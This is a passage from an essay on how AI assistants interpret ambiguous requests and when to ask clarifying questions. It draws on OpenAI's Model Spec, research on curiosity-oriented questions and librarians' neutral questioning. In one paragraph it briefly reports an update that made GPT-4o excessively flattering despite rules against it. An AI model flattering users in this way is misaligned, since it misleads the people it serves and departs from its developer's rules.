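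Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI wants GPT to cover the different possibilities when a request is ambiguous, if it can, and to seek clarification as needed. A reply about daily life, costs and paperwork in Portugal covers several possibilities. OpenAI also wants GPT to use what it knows from earlier conversations without letting that override the details of the present request. In *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, Loupia (2026) describes a user who asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy that the user mentioned in another conversation, even though it may be the reason for the change.

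Earlier versions of the Model Spec treated questions and overstepping differently. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the February 2025 version, which label stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions a "guideline" but avoiding overstepping a "user-level" rule. In the October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), context alone can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule. Under that scheme, an obviously playful conversation could stop the assistant from asking questions, but would not allow it to do more than the user wanted.

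Under the October 2025 version, an assistant that couldn't tell whether a user had changed the subject was also supposed to lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applied, taking account of cues such as the time between messages. This makes sense for an instruction such as "answer in French", but it is riskier to assume that the user's purpose is the same. Someone who breaks off from a tenancy agreement to ask about octopuses probably isn't asking whether the agreement allows them as pets.

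Neither company's guidance on intent explicitly describes a user who has no further goal, though both companies' warnings should discourage an assistant from inventing one. The companies could add a default for such users. A suitable one would be to treat a request as complete unless a mistake would be serious or something in the conversation suggests a further goal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's best guess when nobody has stated a preference, and acknowledges that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use".

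Models don't always follow written guidance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of its rulebook. *SpecEval* (2025), which evaluates how well models follow their developers' specifications, gives the example of an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this.

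### Which questions people welcome

Some questions help an assistant do what the user asked, and others invite the user to think further. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, separated the two in four public collections of conversations. The first, ordinary kind includes "What format should I use?" and also attempts to keep a chat going, such as "Would you like me to continue?" They call the second kind curiosity-oriented, and it includes "What else might explain this?" and "What assumptions are you making?" Curiosity-oriented questions made up 17% to 28% of the questions, depending on the collection.

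The researchers then showed 50 people a series of messages, each with three possible replies: a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question. Participants most often preferred the direct answer. But when asked which reply would make them want to keep thinking or asking about the topic, they more often chose the curiosity-oriented question. They were most receptive to questions when the message concerned advice, creative work or research, and less so when it asked for an explanation. This suggests an assistant should answer the octopus question without asking one back, but could reasonably ask something about Portugal.

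The researchers counted a curiosity-oriented question as useful if participants said it made them curious, a follow-up was appropriate and it wasn't a burden. Of 93 such questions, 18 met this standard by clear agreement and 39 clearly failed it. Participants disagreed about the rest. This is a poor result, given that the researchers had looked for messages where a question might have helped. However, participants were judging replies to other people's messages, so the replies didn't affect any plans of their own. They also had to choose between an answer and a question, though an assistant can answer first and then ask.

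In the conversation logs, users tended to write longer and more inquisitive messages after the assistant asked a curiosity-oriented question than after it asked an ordinary one. Borah and colleagues don't claim that the questions caused this, since a user who is already interested may prompt the assistant to ask them. In a separate analysis that followed users over several messages, those who had received a curiosity-oriented question showed less curiosity in their next three messages. The researchers also warn developers not to use such questions just to prolong conversations. A user who asked out of passing curiosity may be happy to leave the subject there.

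Other experiments give more reasons for caution. The simulated users in *DiscoverLLM* couldn't answer open questions about wants they hadn't yet discovered. In Sikes and Sreedharan's planning puzzles, models that asked questions added more false goals.

### What librarians ask

Librarians have dealt with this problem for much longer. They use a *reference interview*, a conversation to find out what a reader needs, because readers often ask for something else. Someone who asks where the travel books are, for example, may only want to know how much it rains in Lisbon in March.

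In 1986 Brenda Dervin, a communication researcher, and Patricia Dewdney, who studied libraries, proposed *neutral questioning* as a way to conduct these interviews. They were wary of closed questions, such as "Do you want a guidebook or a history?" A librarian who asks this has already guessed what the reader needs, and the reader has to choose among the guesses. A neutral question is open, so readers can answer in their own terms, but it directs them towards one of three subjects: the situation that led them to ask, the gap in what they know, or the use they hope to make of the answer.

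The assistant can ask "What would you like to know about Portugal?" to find out what information the person is missing. The person with the job offer might say "how to register with a doctor", and the person who saw the poster might say "whether it's as sunny as it looks". Both can answer without explaining why they want to know. If someone replies "I'm not sure", the assistant should offer some possibilities instead of asking another open question.

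An assistant shouldn't copy the librarian's whole interview. A librarian may have to spend twenty minutes searching, so a minute of questions is worthwhile, but an assistant can produce a general answer in seconds and let the user respond to it. Someone at a reference desk has also gone to some trouble to ask, so they are less likely to be idly curious than someone typing a message while a file uploads.

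### Does "What is this for?" presume a plan?

A critic can object that questions about purpose still assume the user has a plan, which is the assumption they were supposed to avoid. An assistant that asks "What is this for?" only stops guessing what the plan is. Neutral questioning is open to the same objection when it includes questions about how a reader plans to use some information, since these assume that the reader plans to use it.

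The objection is right about what the question assumes, but users can reject an assumption more easily in a question than in an answer. They can say "Nothing, I just wondered," much as O'Brien's idle finger-drummer can say "No reason." Even if everyone answered this way, the question would waste only a few seconds.

When an assistant asks what a request is for, people may make up a purpose because the question seems to require one, as some of Schachner and Carey's viewers may have done for Tim. Someone who asks about octopuses for no reason might say "a school project" because it sounds more respectable, and the assistant might then give them a worksheet they don't need.

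An assistant can reduce this risk by making "no reason" an easy answer. For example, it can ask, "Is this for something in particular, or were you just wondering?" Dervin and Dewdney would have distrusted this because it is a closed question, but it lets people say they have no plan and doesn't force them to choose between the assistant's guesses. The assistant should also accept "I don't know yet" from someone like Ruth.

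Usually the assistant doesn't need to ask about purpose. The purpose matters only for choosing between replies, so the assistant can ask about whatever would settle that choice. It can identify the emergency by asking "Is it out of the water now?", without making anyone justify their curiosity. For Portugal, it can ask "Would you like more on daily life or on the paperwork?"

The assistant should answer first and ask afterwards, unless a mistake would be serious or it can't answer without more information. People can ignore a follow-up question once they have their answer, but if they have to explain why they want a poem about a toaster before they can read it, they may lose interest.
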